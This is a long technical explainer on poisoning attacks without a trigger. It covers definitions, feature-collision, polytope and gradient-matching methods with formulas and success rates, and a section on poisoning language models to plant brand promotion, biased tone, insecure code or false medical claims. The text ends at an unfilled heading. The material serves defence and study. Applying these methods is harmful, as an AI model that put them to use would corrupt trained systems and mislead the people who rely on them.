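# Detecting and mitigating poisoning attacks on neural networks that use no trigger

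## Data poisoning with and without a trigger

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds examples to the training set, or alters existing ones, so that the trained model makes mistakes the attacker has chosen. The way developers collect data makes this possible. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) cites two scraped datasets, Open Images with about 9 million samples and Amazon Products with about 233 million, and notes that proper vetting is often infeasible at this scale.

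Poisoning attacks differ in whether the attacker needs access to the deployed model's inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to misbehave whenever an input contains a particular mark, called a trigger, and must later add the trigger to an input. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) distinguish backdoor attacks from training-only attacks, which don't require this access. A training-only attack that targets specific inputs is called adversarial poisoning or triggerless poisoning.

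### How a classifier learns

A neural network classifier is a long mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Given an image, the function returns a probability for each label it can assign, and the most probable label is its answer. Training sets the weights. For each labelled example a loss measures how far the answer falls from the label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label. On a picture labelled "stop", a network that gives "stop" a probability of 0.99 incurs a loss of about 0.01; a network that gives it 0.01 incurs a loss of about 4.6. The training procedure then changes the weights in small steps to bring down the average loss over all *n* examples:

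$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label and $\ell$ is the loss. The formula does not distinguish true labels from false ones, or an honest contributor's pictures from an attacker's. If a few pictures of stop signs in the training set are labeled "speed limit", a network flexible enough to fit them will tend to predict that label for them.

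A label's decision region is the set of all inputs to which a trained classifier gives that label. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which presents a widely used method for finding backdoors, describes classification as partitioning a high-dimensional space. A successful poisoning attack moves the boundaries between regions so that one label, called the infected label, covers inputs that belong elsewhere. *PoisHygiene* (Guo, Wang and Liu, 2020) divides the infected label's decision region into a healthy region, which the label would have had without the attack, and a poisoned region.

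A neural network processes an image's pixels through a series of layers to produce a label. The output of a late layer is a vector called the feature representation of the image. Two images with nearby vectors usually get the same label, even if they look different to a person. Images that look alike can also have distant vectors, and an attacker can exploit this by making a small change to the pixels, hard for a person to notice, that moves an image far in feature space.

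### Attacks that lower accuracy and attacks that do not

An availability attack aims to make a model fail in general. A survey by Goldblum and colleagues describes one on SpamBayes, an email filter. The attacker fills spam messages with words from ordinary correspondence, and after training on them the filter starts to score legitimate mail as spam. An integrity attack aims to change only chosen predictions. The same survey cites Venomave, an attack on speech recognition that alters how a system classifies one particular person's utterance of one digit.

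Integrity attacks are harder to detect than availability attacks. A careful owner measures a model's accuracy on held-out labelled examples before release. An availability attack lowers this accuracy, which is why Guo and colleagues leave such attacks out of their study. An integrity attack may not affect it at all, because the test set probably does not contain the target. Even if the target is one picture in a test set of 10,000, misclassifying it lowers accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point, less than the usual difference between two training runs on unpoisoned data.

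### Backdoors and adversarial poisoning defined

A backdoored traffic-sign classifier labels a bare stop sign correctly but labels the same sign "speed limit" once the attacker has put a small sticker on it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) uses this example, and Bolun Wang's conference slides on *Neural Cleanse* extend it to "yield" and "do not enter" signs, which the classifier also labels "speed limit" when the trigger is present. In adversarial poisoning, the classifier labels certain unaltered stop signs "speed limit" and labels the other signs correctly.

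The formal definition of a backdoor rests on a trigger function $\tau$, which takes an input and returns the same input with the trigger on it. *CatBack* (2025), a work on backdoors in tabular data, gives the attacker's aim in one line:

$$F_\theta(\tau(x)) = y' \quad \text{for every input } x$$

where $y'$ is the infected label. Predictions on inputs without the trigger must meanwhile stay roughly as they would have been. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, call the two requirements effectiveness and imperceptibility. Wang and colleagues are stricter and want the misbehaviour to occur "if and only if" someone adds the trigger.

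Adversarial poisoning has no $\tau$. The attacker picks a set of targets $A$ before training and wants

$$F_\theta(x) = y' \quad \text{for every } x \in A, \text{ with } x \text{ unmodified}$$

and ordinary behaviour outside $A$. Wang and colleagues mention the case of an image of Barack Obama's face that an attacker labels "Bill Gates". They class it as adversarial poisoning and expressly not as a backdoor. For language models, which produce text and not labels, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, put a task in the place of $A$. The poisoned model should work the attacker's content into nearly all of its responses on the target task and into almost none of its responses on other tasks.

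The two attacks suit different attackers. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose new targets after training, but someone must add the trigger to each one, for example by putting a sticker on a sign. Guo and colleagues point out that backdoors share this shortcoming of having to modify inputs at test time with evasion attacks, in which the attacker perturbs an input to fool a model that was not poisoned. Adversarial poisoning requires no change to the input, so it leaves nothing on the sign for anyone to find, but the attacker cannot change the target once training has ended.

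### The objection that every condition is a trigger

One could argue that these definitions describe the same thing, because a poisoned model misbehaves under some condition, and any such condition could be called a trigger. Some papers come close to using the word this way. *BadPatches* (2025), on attacks against vision models, defines a trigger as any "predefined condition" that brings out the attacker's output, and *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses the term "trigger condition". The mathematics also allows it. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any function that returns 1 for some inputs and 0 for the others, which covers both a function that returns 1 when a sticker is present and one that returns 1 for the attacker's chosen stop signs.

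Their experiments give the objection some support. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, without changing the labels. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to predict "cat". They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. In a model trained on the original data, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make the model predict "tennis ball". They cite earlier work in which antlers had the same effect for "deer". They conclude that, without further assumptions, the distinction between a backdoor trigger and a natural feature is "largely artificial".

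That conclusion is too narrow to fully support the objection. Hats, tennis balls and antlers can all be added to a picture. The experiments blur the line between planted and natural features, but they don't show whether a condition that nobody can add to an input belongs in the same group. A defender needs to know whether an attacker can apply the condition to an input the model handles correctly and make the model fail, whether the same change works across many inputs, and whether the change is small or compact.

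Detectors rely on all three properties. Wang and colleagues reason that if a trigger exists, a change no larger than the trigger moves any input into the infected label's region, whereas every other label should require a much larger change. A search can find this small change because it can be applied to any input and is the same for all of them. A list of chosen stop signs gives the search no such change to find. Applying a trigger also leaves the correct label unchanged, since a stop sign with a sticker is still a stop sign.

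A backdoor can have the second and third properties only in part. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) distinguishes local triggers, such as a patch in a fixed position, from global ones that spread over most or all of the image. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) notes that a trigger may vary from sample to sample, and may work only on inputs from one source class. An attack therefore counts as a backdoor if the attacker can apply the condition, and can apply it to more than one input. Compactness mostly affects how easily a search finds the trigger.

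| Condition for misbehaviour | Can the attacker apply it? | Does it work across inputs? | Is it compact? | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Backdoor |
| Faint noise over the whole image | Yes | Yes | No | Backdoor |
| Sunglasses on a face | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Backdoor |
| Patch that first appears at test time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Backdoor |
| Text rewritten in a set style | Yes | Yes | No | Backdoor |
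| One photograph | No | No | No | Adversarial poisoning |
| Every member of a class | No | No | No | Adversarial poisoning |
| Stop signs under snow | Rarely | Partly | No | Adversarial poisoning, unless the attacker can add the snow |
| A task given to a language model | Only by changing the request | No | No | Adversarial poisoning |

### Hard cases

Research on triggerless attacks usually studies a single target image. The terminology is unsettled: Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *CLEAR*, call an attack on one or a few specific samples a "sample-targeted backdoor", although they stress that it has no trigger and that trigger-based detectors therefore fail on it. In face recognition, the attacker may be the target and can show their own face to the camera, but the face is not a trigger because the attacker cannot put it on other people. A physical stop sign is harder to target than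 one image file because every change in camera angle or light produces a new input. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the restriction to single images inessential and say that an attacker could design triggerless poisons for a whole collection.

An attack on a whole class makes it harder to keep accuracy intact. If a classifier with 40 equally common classes labels every stop sign "speed limit", it loses only 2.5 points of overall accuracy, but anyone who checks accuracy class by class will see the failure. The attack is much harder to detect when the class lies outside the model's task, because an ordinary test set contains no examples of it. Guo and colleagues show a traffic-sign model whose poisoned training data included mislabelled pictures of aeroplanes and McDonald's signs. The model also gave the wrong label to new pictures of the same things.

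An attack can also target a subpopulation, which is broader than a single image but narrower than a class, such as stop signs of one make or stop signs under snow. The attack is adversarial poisoning if the attacker waits for real snow, but if they can spray artificial snow on any sign to make the attack work, the artificial snow is a trigger.

Sunglasses can also be a trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists glasses among "semantic" triggers, which are natural attributes or accessories used in place of a patch. Glasses qualify because anyone can put on a pair. If the poisoned model instead misidentifies one man who happens to wear sunglasses, and identifies everyone else correctly with or without them, the sunglasses are incidental. When the weakness comes from unpoisoned data, as with the tennis ball, the model has a usable trigger even though nobody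 poisoned it. *EX-RAY* (2021) calls such weaknesses natural backdoors and offers a method for distinguishing them from injected ones.

The "hidden trigger" attack of Saha and colleagues is a backdoor, because the attacker has to modify the input at test time to cause errors, but its trigger is not visible in the training data. The poisoned images look like the class they are labeled as, while their feature representations lie close to those of patched images from another class. The attacker keeps the patch secret until test time, then pastes it onto new images. In a two-class classifier, a randomly placed patch covering less than 2% of the image cut accuracy on unseen images from 98% to 40%.

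The most disputed cases involve language models. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, study models that insert planted content whenever they perform one kind of task, such as writing a short verse. They observe that the activating condition is not a span of text that an auditor can insert or remove. Although the words "write a verse" are a span of text, adding them to a translation request changes what the user is asking for and therefore the right answer, whereas adding a sticker to a stop sign leaves the correct label unchanged. Topics are less clear-cut than tasks, because an attacker can sometimes add a mention of a person or company to an unrelated request. If that mention alone brings out the planted behaviour, it is a trigger.

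### Names that cut across the distinction

Papers use the terms "backdoor" and "triggerless" inconsistently. *Lethe* (2025), which proposes a way to clean backdoored language models, uses the term "triggerless backdoor attacks" for attacks in which meaning, topic or syntax acts as the trigger. One of its examples is text rewritten in a distinctive style. An attacker can rewrite almost any sentence this way, so by the test above this is an ordinary backdoor with a diffuse trigger. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the opposite error and classes an attack without a trigger as a backdoor. In its example, an attacker plants bomb-making instructions in web pages about a Swiss dish, so that a plain question about the recipe draws the harmful answer without anyone adding anything to the question.

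The most confusing term is "clean-label", which means that every poisoned example still carries the label a person would give it, whether or not the attack uses a trigger. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, divides backdoors into dirty-label and clean-label forms; the hidden-trigger attack is clean-label. Adversarial poisoning can also use plainly false labels, for example by labelling some stop signs as speed limit signs. Claims that an attack is clean-label need checking, because Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some published "clean-label" poisons were visibly distorted, including a cat that had become unrecognisable.

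Official and academic taxonomies divide these attacks differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning as separate attacks. It puts clean-label poisoning under both availability and integrity, and lists the clean-label backdoor separately. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) contrasts "untargeted data poisoning" with "targeted backdoor poisoning", which leaves no category for targeted attacks without a trigger. When a defence is said to stop "poisoning" or "backdoors", readers therefore have to check whether the test inputs were modified in the experiments to know whether the attacks used a trigger.

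### What a defender may hold

A defender's options depend on their access to the data and the model. A company that gathers its own data and trains its own model has full access to both, so it can inspect the examples, remove some and retrain. Someone who downloads a finished model has the weights, so they can read its internal activations or train it further, but they usually can't access the original data. A customer who uses the model over the internet can only send queries, and the answers may contain full probabilities or only a label or text. Defenders need the training data to search for corrupted examples or to train in a way that resists them. They can flag or repair a finished model without that data, but they need some other source of knowledge about how the model should behave.

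Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has the trained network, a set of correctly labelled samples and enough computing power to test and modify the network. The samples are useful in searching for a trigger, because a trigger takes effect when added to them. They help far less against adversarial poisoning, where the poisoned model classifies nearly all of them correctly. Poisoned samples may also be correctly labelled, so it is hard to tell by eye whether data is clean.

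A defender can also use a reference model, one that the defender believes to be clean. Guo and colleagues do without the original training set and compare the suspect model with others trained for the same task. These reference models can be much less accurate than the best available. An accuracy of 60% was enough for handwritten digits, where the best models reach 99%, and 76% was enough for traffic signs, where the best reach 98%. But training one from scratch can require a lot of data. It took 1.5% of the original dataset for digits, 30% for traffic signs, and 40% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A defender who draws that much data from the same public source as the victim risks poisoning the reference model too.

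Sun and colleagues' *Localize-and-Detect* relies mainly on queries. The auditor compares the probabilities that a fine-tuned language model and its base model assign to the next token (a word or piece of a word), and needs only the five most likely tokens at each position. The auditor has no access to the weights or the fine-tuning data. But the base model is an imperfect reference because benign fine-tuning also changes the probabilities, and the method assumes that the target is among the 141 candidate tasks it starts with.

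The attacker's powers also vary between studies. Guo and colleagues allow an attacker who controls the whole training process, while the attacker in *Localize-and-Detect* can only insert data and cannot control the base model, the training algorithm or the order of the examples. After an accident, the defender may also have the misclassified input, such as the stop sign. An investigator can then ask which training examples pushed the model towards its answer on that input, which nobody could ask before the attack succeeded.

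## How poisoning works without a trigger

Poisoning without a trigger relies on generalisation. The attacker controls some training examples, and the network carries what it learns from them over to a target that the attacker never touches. A single training step shows how this happens. Let $\phi(x)$ be the feature representation of an input $x$, and suppose the last layer scores each label $k$ by multiplying $\phi(x)$ with a weight vector $w_k$. When training takes a step of size $\alpha$ on a poisoned example $x_p$ that carries the infected label $y'$, the cross-entropy loss changes the weights for that label as follows:

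$$w_{y'} \leftarrow w_{y'} + \alpha\,(1-p)\,\phi(x_p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the network gave to $y'$ before the step. The score of $y'$ on another input, the target $x_t$, therefore rises by

$$\alpha\,(1-p)\;\phi(x_p)\cdot\phi(x_t)$$

The product $\phi(x_p)\cdot\phi(x_t)$ is large when the two feature representations point in the same direction. Training on an example therefore makes the network more likely to assign that example's label to inputs with similar features, including inputs that are not in the training set. To exploit this, an attacker needs examples that have the label the attacker wants the target to receive and whose features in the network are similar to the target's. The examples don't have to look like the target to a person.

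### Mislabelled examples

An attacker who controls the labels can add pictures of the target itself to the training data. If the target is a single image, one copy with the wrong label is enough. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the obvious attack for anyone who can insert whatever data they like.

Poisoning a whole group of inputs is harder because honest examples push back. Suppose the training set holds 1,000 pictures of stop signs that the network cannot tell apart, and the attacker has relabelled 300 of them "speed limit". If the network gives "speed limit" a probability of $q$ on these pictures, its average loss on them is

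$$-0.3\log q \;-\; 0.7\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.3$. The network still answers "stop". To change the answer, false labels must outnumber true ones among the pictures that the network treats as alike. This favours targets with few honest neighbours, such as an uncommon make of sign. It also explains why the aeroplanes in Guo and colleagues' traffic-sign model were such easy targets: a dataset of traffic signs contains no correctly labelled aeroplanes to pull the other way.

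Mislabelling should be visible in the data, since the label contradicts the picture. A person can spot it, and a program can detect it by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours in feature space, which is why Geiping and colleagues consider such attacks easy to detect. In the finished model, the poisoned region has to be wide enough to include unseen members of the class, so a defender who has a few of those members can find the region by running the model on them.

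### Feature collision

Often the attacker does not control the labels. A company may scrape pictures from the web and pay people to label them, in which case a picture of a stop sign will get the label "stop". Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a way round this. The attacker starts from a base image $x_b$, an ordinary picture that belongs to the class of the infected label, and alters it slightly so that its feature representation lands on that of the target. The poison is the solution of

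$$x_p = \arg\min_x \;\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

The first term draws the poison towards the target in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the base image, so that a person will label it as the base class, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker solves this by starting from the base image and alternating between a gradient step that reduces the distance in feature space and a step that moves the pixels part of the way back towards the base.

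Suppose the target is a fish and the base is a dog. A clean network would classify the poison as a fish because its features are close to those of fish, but the person labelling it sees a dog. When the owner retrains the network with this example included, training corrects the apparent error by moving the boundary between the classes until the poison falls on the dog side. The target is very close to the poison in feature space, so it usually ends up on the dog side too. Training does not prevent this, because the target is not in the training set.

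The attack works best in transfer learning, where a developer takes a network that someone else has trained on a large collection, keeps its layers fixed and trains only a new last layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by training InceptionV3, a widely used image network, to tell dogs from fish. They trained the last layer on 900 pictures of each, plus one poisoned image, and repeated the experiment 1,099 times with a different test image as the target each time. The attack succeeded every time, while an earlier method succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The poisoned networks gave the false label a median probability of 99.6%. Overall accuracy, which was 99.5% before poisoning, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at most. The boundary between the two classes rotated by an average of 23 degrees, mostly during the first pass through the data.

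The task made the attack easier because the last layer, with 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, was bound to fit the poison too. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a perfect success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning.

In a second set of experiments, Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network, starting from pretrained weights, and a single poison no longer worked. Training changed the early layers so that the poison's features moved back among those of its labelled class, while the target's features stayed with those of its own class. The last layer's boundary hardly moved. The poison is crafted to exploit flaws in how the early layers extract features, and training on it corrects them.

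Before optimising each base image, they blended in a faint copy of the target, at up to 30% opacity, to stop the network from separating the poison from the target. They also used many poisons made from different base images. A network might learn to tell the target bird from one altered dog, but it has more trouble finding features that separate the bird from 50 different altered dogs at once. With 50 poisons, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. It worked more often on unusual targets, succeeding on 70% of the aeroplanes that the network had classified with the least confidence, compared with 53% of aeroplanes chosen at random.

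These two settings should leave different traces. If the early layers are fixed, a poison labelled "dog" stays surrounded by fish in feature space, and the last layer's boundary turns visibly. If all the layers are trained, the boundary stays where it was and the target's features move to the class named on the poisons' labels. A defender who examines the poisons with the poisoned network may then see nothing unusual, because that network has already learned to place them with their labelled class. A separate clean network would be better for this check. A faint image of the target may also be visible in the poisons' pixels, though it is easier to spot for someone who knows what the target looks like.

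### StingRay and the polytope attacks

Feature collision also works on data other than images. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) presents StingRay, an attack that uses the same approach against several kinds of classifier. StingRay picks training examples near the target that already have the label the attacker wants, changes a few of their features to match the target's, and discards any altered example that harms other predictions too much. It repeats this until the attacker's own copy of the classifier misclassifies the target.

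StingRay was tested on several systems, including a detector of malicious Android apps. To get a malicious app past the detector, an attacker adds about ten of that app's features, such as permission to change the user's contacts, to each of a set of harmless apps. If the training set contains enough of these altered apps, the classifier learns that harmless apps can have such features. The attack used at most 425 altered apps, or 0.5% of the training set. StingRay needed much more control over the training data when it attacked image classifiers. Neural networks train on small batches of examples, and the poisons had to fill between 12.5% and 100% of each batch, which Shafahi and colleagues call possibly unrealistic.

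A more serious weakness of feature collision is that the attacker has to know the victim's feature extractor. Two networks trained on the same pictures arrange them differently in feature space, so a poison that sits on the target in one may be far from it in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, addressed this by surrounding the target with poisons. Their attack, Convex Polytope, rests on a fact about linear classifiers such as a network's last layer. The set of points to which a linear classifier gives a label is convex: if it contains several points, it also contains every weighted average of them. So if the target's feature representation is a weighted average of those of the poisons,

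$$\phi(x_t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,\phi\big(x_p^{(j)}\big),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j=1$$

then any last layer that classifies all $k$ poisons as labelled must give the target the same label. Zhu and colleagues prove the converse as well. If the target lies outside the shape that the poisons span, some linear classifier fits all the poisons and still gets the target right.

The attacker searches for small pixel changes to the poisons that bring the target as close as possible to such an average in several substitute networks at once. The weights $c_j$ can differ between networks, which makes this much easier than forcing every poison onto the target in every network. This approach also leaves less of the target visible in the poisons. When Zhu and colleagues attacked a picture of a fish with ordinary feature collision across several networks, almost a whole fish appeared in one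 of the poisons.

In the main experiment, each attack altered five ship images among the 500 used for fine-tuning, to make a network label a particular frog "ship". Feature collision never succeeded on more than half of the frogs on any victim network tested, while Convex Polytope succeeded on close to half or more on most networks. The guarantee applies only to the last layer, and only if the target falls inside the shape in the victim's own feature space, which the attacker cannot check. When the victim trained all its layers, the basic attack almost never worked. Building the shape in several layers at once raised success above 60% on architectures that the attacker had used as substitutes, but GoogLeNet, which has a quite different architecture, remained hard to poison.

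Convex Polytope stops as soon as the target is inside the shape, often just inside the edge, so a small difference between networks can leave it outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) pushes the target towards the centre, which raised the success rate by about 50% on some victim networks. Polytope poisons should be harder to find than collisions because no single poison has to lie close to the target. The group still has to surround the target, but a check that examines one example at a time could miss this.

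### Gradient matching

All these attacks aim at a location in feature space, but training from scratch creates a new feature space. To poison a network trained from scratch, an attacker has to plan for the whole course of training. This problem has two levels. The attacker chooses changes to the data, and training on the changed data must produce weights that give the target the infected label. Solving it exactly would require tracing the effect of each pixel through every step of training, which is not feasible for a deep network. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) traces only a few steps at a time and averages over many networks at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues estimate that preparing this attack takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data.

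Their own attack is far cheaper. It asks only that the poisons push the weights in the direction in which the mislabelled target would have pushed them. Let

$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F_\theta(x_t),y'\big),\qquad g_p=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i+\Delta_i),y_i\big)$$

The first is the gradient that training would follow if the target were in the dataset with the infected label. The second is the combined gradient of $P$ poisons, each an ordinary image $x_i$ with its proper label $y_i$ and a small pixel change $\Delta_i$. The attacker chooses the changes to minimise

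$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is zero when they point the same way. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the size of gradients varies greatly during training.

When the victim takes a training step of size $\alpha$ along $-g_p$, the attacker's loss changes by roughly $-\alpha\langle g_t, g_p\rangle$, so it goes down if the gradients are aligned. The product of feature representations at the start of this section is the last layer's contribution to the same quantity. Gradient matching includes the weights of every layer, so it does not depend on the early layers staying fixed.

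To make the poisons, the attacker takes one trained clean network, picks some training images that already carry the infected label and adds small random changes to them. The attacker then adjusts these changes over 250 steps, each time shifting, cropping or flipping the images at random and reducing any pixel change that is too large. The attacker repeats this eight times from different starting points and keeps the set with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$. The random transformations are important because victims routinely apply them to their own training images. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 32.5% when only the victim used them and 91.25% when the attacker did too.

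Geiping and colleagues also prove that if the two gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, the attacker's loss keeps falling until its gradient vanishes. A vanishing gradient does not guarantee that the target gets the wrong label. The attacker also aligns the gradients for only one set of weights, while the victim's network starts from random weights and passes through thousands of others, so the case that alignment carries over is empirical. Geiping and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients while training two ResNet-18 networks, one on poisoned data and one on clean data. It stayed positive to the end on poisoned data, whereas ordinary training on clean data moved the weights against the attacker's objective.

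On CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues had a poison budget of 1% of the training images and could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their attack succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. With the same budget, MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time, the Bullseye objective 3.75% and feature collision 1.25%. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, they altered one image in 2,000 by at most 8 per pixel value and succeeded against ResNet-18 80% of the time. Crafting the poisons took under four hours on a graphics processor; they estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

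Each experiment used only ten combinations of poisons and target, with eight victim networks for each, so the percentages are rough. The gap between gradient matching and the collision attacks is too wide for this imprecision to matter.

Unlike feature collision, gradient matching does not leave the poisons clustered around the target. Geiping and colleagues found them distributed in feature space much like clean images. A defender could still look for training examples whose gradients align with $g_t$, but computing $g_t$ requires the target and the infected label, and the defender knows neither before seeing the attack succeed. An investigator who has the misclassified input can compute $g_t$.

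In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) extend the method from classifiers to world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions so that the agent can plan. The attacker changes some of the recorded outcomes in the logs that a developer uses to fine-tune such a model. The attacker first searches for a harmful world model that stays close to the real dynamics, then picks the log entries that disagree most with it and alters them so that training on them pushes the victim's weights towards the harmful model. The altered outcomes stay within the range of the clean model's normal prediction errors, which makes them hard to single out. In simulated control tasks, the poisoned agents performed substantially worse. Most of the experiments assumed that the attacker knows the victim's weights. The attack aims to lower overall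 performance, so it is closer to an availability attack than to the poisoning of one target.

### How far success depends on the test

The success rates above come from experiments that differ in network, training method, budget and permitted pixel change. Schwarzschild and colleagues reran the older attacks under common conditions to see how much these differences matter. They started with settings modelled on the original papers, where feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and Convex Polytope 88%, and then changed one setting at a time.

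Neither original paper had tested its attack on networks pretrained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method for image networks, or with random flips and crops. With both, the success rate of feature collision fell to 51% and that of Convex Polytope to 19%. Both rates were below 20% against architectures that the attacker had not used to craft the poisons. Feature collision was also specific to the exact target image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped that image left to right, the attack worked only 7% of the time.

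They also show that the usual way of stating a poison budget, as a percentage of the dataset, is not enough to measure an attacker's strength. With the poisoned share fixed at 1%, success varied with the size of the dataset, and so did which of the two attacks was more successful.

Their benchmark allows no pixel value to change by more than 8 out of 255. It picks the targets and base images at random and uses the same ones for every attack. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may alter 25 of 2,500 images in the transfer-learning tests and 500 images in training from scratch. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the limit is 250 images in both cases. The table gives success rates in percent, and its last row shows a backdoor attack under the same limits.

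| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer only, known network | CIFAR-10, last layer only, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, last layer only, known network | TinyImageNet, last layer only, unknown network | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.33 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Convex Polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.67 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 44.0 |
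| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26.0 | not tested | not tested | 32.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.67 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time in the main comparison by Geiping and colleagues, who invented it, but only 26% of the time in this benchmark. The benchmark halves the permitted pixel change and averages over three architectures, only one of which the attacker has used to craft the poisons. When Geiping and colleagues ran the benchmark themselves, they got 45% against ResNet-18, on which they had crafted the poisons, and 8% against VGG11, an older design. When they crafted the poisons on six networks covering all three architectures, success against VGG11 rose to 35% and the average to about 41%. Much of the attack's apparent weakness therefore came from crafting the poisons on a single architecture, and an attacker can use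 several.

The low figures for unknown networks are also of limited reassurance because developers who train only a last layer commonly start from a public network, which an attacker can download too, as Shafahi and colleagues point out. The columns for a known network apply to these developers, and Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% and 100% of the time in those columns. A developer who trains from scratch, with an architecture the attacker cannot guess, faces a much smaller risk from any one attempt, but an attacker who would accept any of several targets can make several attempts.

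### Tests against working services

Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a survey of 28 organisations in which data poisoning was the most feared attack on machine-learning systems. The survey did not count incidents. Researchers have also tried parts of these attacks on commercial services, which gives some idea of how well they work outside a laboratory.

Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier on a customer's data without showing the customer the network. They altered 0.1% of the images, changing each pixel value by up to 32, much more than in their main experiments. In all five runs, the attackers' intended label was among the model's five most likely answers for the target image, and in one run it came first. The experiment shows that the attack can affect a network the attackers have never seen, but they tried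 only one target, so it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed.

Suciu and colleagues tested whether an outside party would give the poisons the label the attacker needs. They submitted thousands of altered Android apps to VirusTotal, an online antivirus service whose verdicts served as labels for the malware detector's training data. Among apps whose unaltered originals still passed as harmless, 89% also passed after the alteration. Clean-label poisoning of this detector would therefore not require access to the people or systems that assign the labels.

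### Language models

A language model learns to continue text. In fine-tuning, each example usually consists of a request $q$ and a response made up of tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, and the loss is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P_\theta\big(w_j \mid q,\,w_1,\dots,w_{j-1}\big)$$

Each token of a response is the label for the text before it. An attacker who can contribute examples therefore writes both the input and the labels, and does not need hidden changes like those made to images. Training on a response that recommends a certain brand makes the brand's name more likely after that request. The name also becomes more likely after requests that the model represents in a similar way, for the same reason that a mislabelled stop sign affects other stop signs. Unpoisoned examples of other tasks keep the probability low elsewhere. The poisoned and unpoisoned examples together can confine the planted behaviour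 to one kind of request, which is the aim in *PoisonForge*.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some attacks have no explicit trigger and instead use a concept already present in natural data to select which examples to poison. For instance, the attacker might alter the responses in every example about a certain company. The review also describes attacks that depend on time, in which a model can learn to misbehave on text about events after a certain date, even if nobody tells it the date. As with snow on a stop sign, whether this condition counts as a trigger depends on whether the attacker can supply it or has to wait for it.

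Of the things an attacker can plant, fixed content such as a slogan or a link is the easiest to notice, because the same words recur in responses to one kind of request. A shift in sentiment is harder to notice because it needs no recurring words. If each response about a company is slightly less favorable than it would otherwise have been, a reviewer may find nothing wrong with any single response. The bias appears only when someone compares many of them with responses about similar companies.

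Insecure code can go unnoticed because it works. A request for a function that stores passwords seldom specifies how to protect them, so a response that uses an outdated method still does what the user asked, and a reviewer who only runs the code will accept it. The planted flaw is in what the code does rather than in any particular string. Attackers can also poison facts during pretraining, when the model trains on large amounts of text without requests attached, for example by planting medical articles that are sound apart from one false claim.

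Each of these attacks changes what the model is likely to write next on the target's subject. A defender can look for this change without knowing the planted content, but needs queries that reach the right task or topic and something to compare the answers with. Fixed content should sharply raise the probability of a few tokens. A colder tone or a weaker choice of algorithm spreads the change over many tokens, each of which a clean model could also reasonably write.

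## Why backdoor detectors miss it

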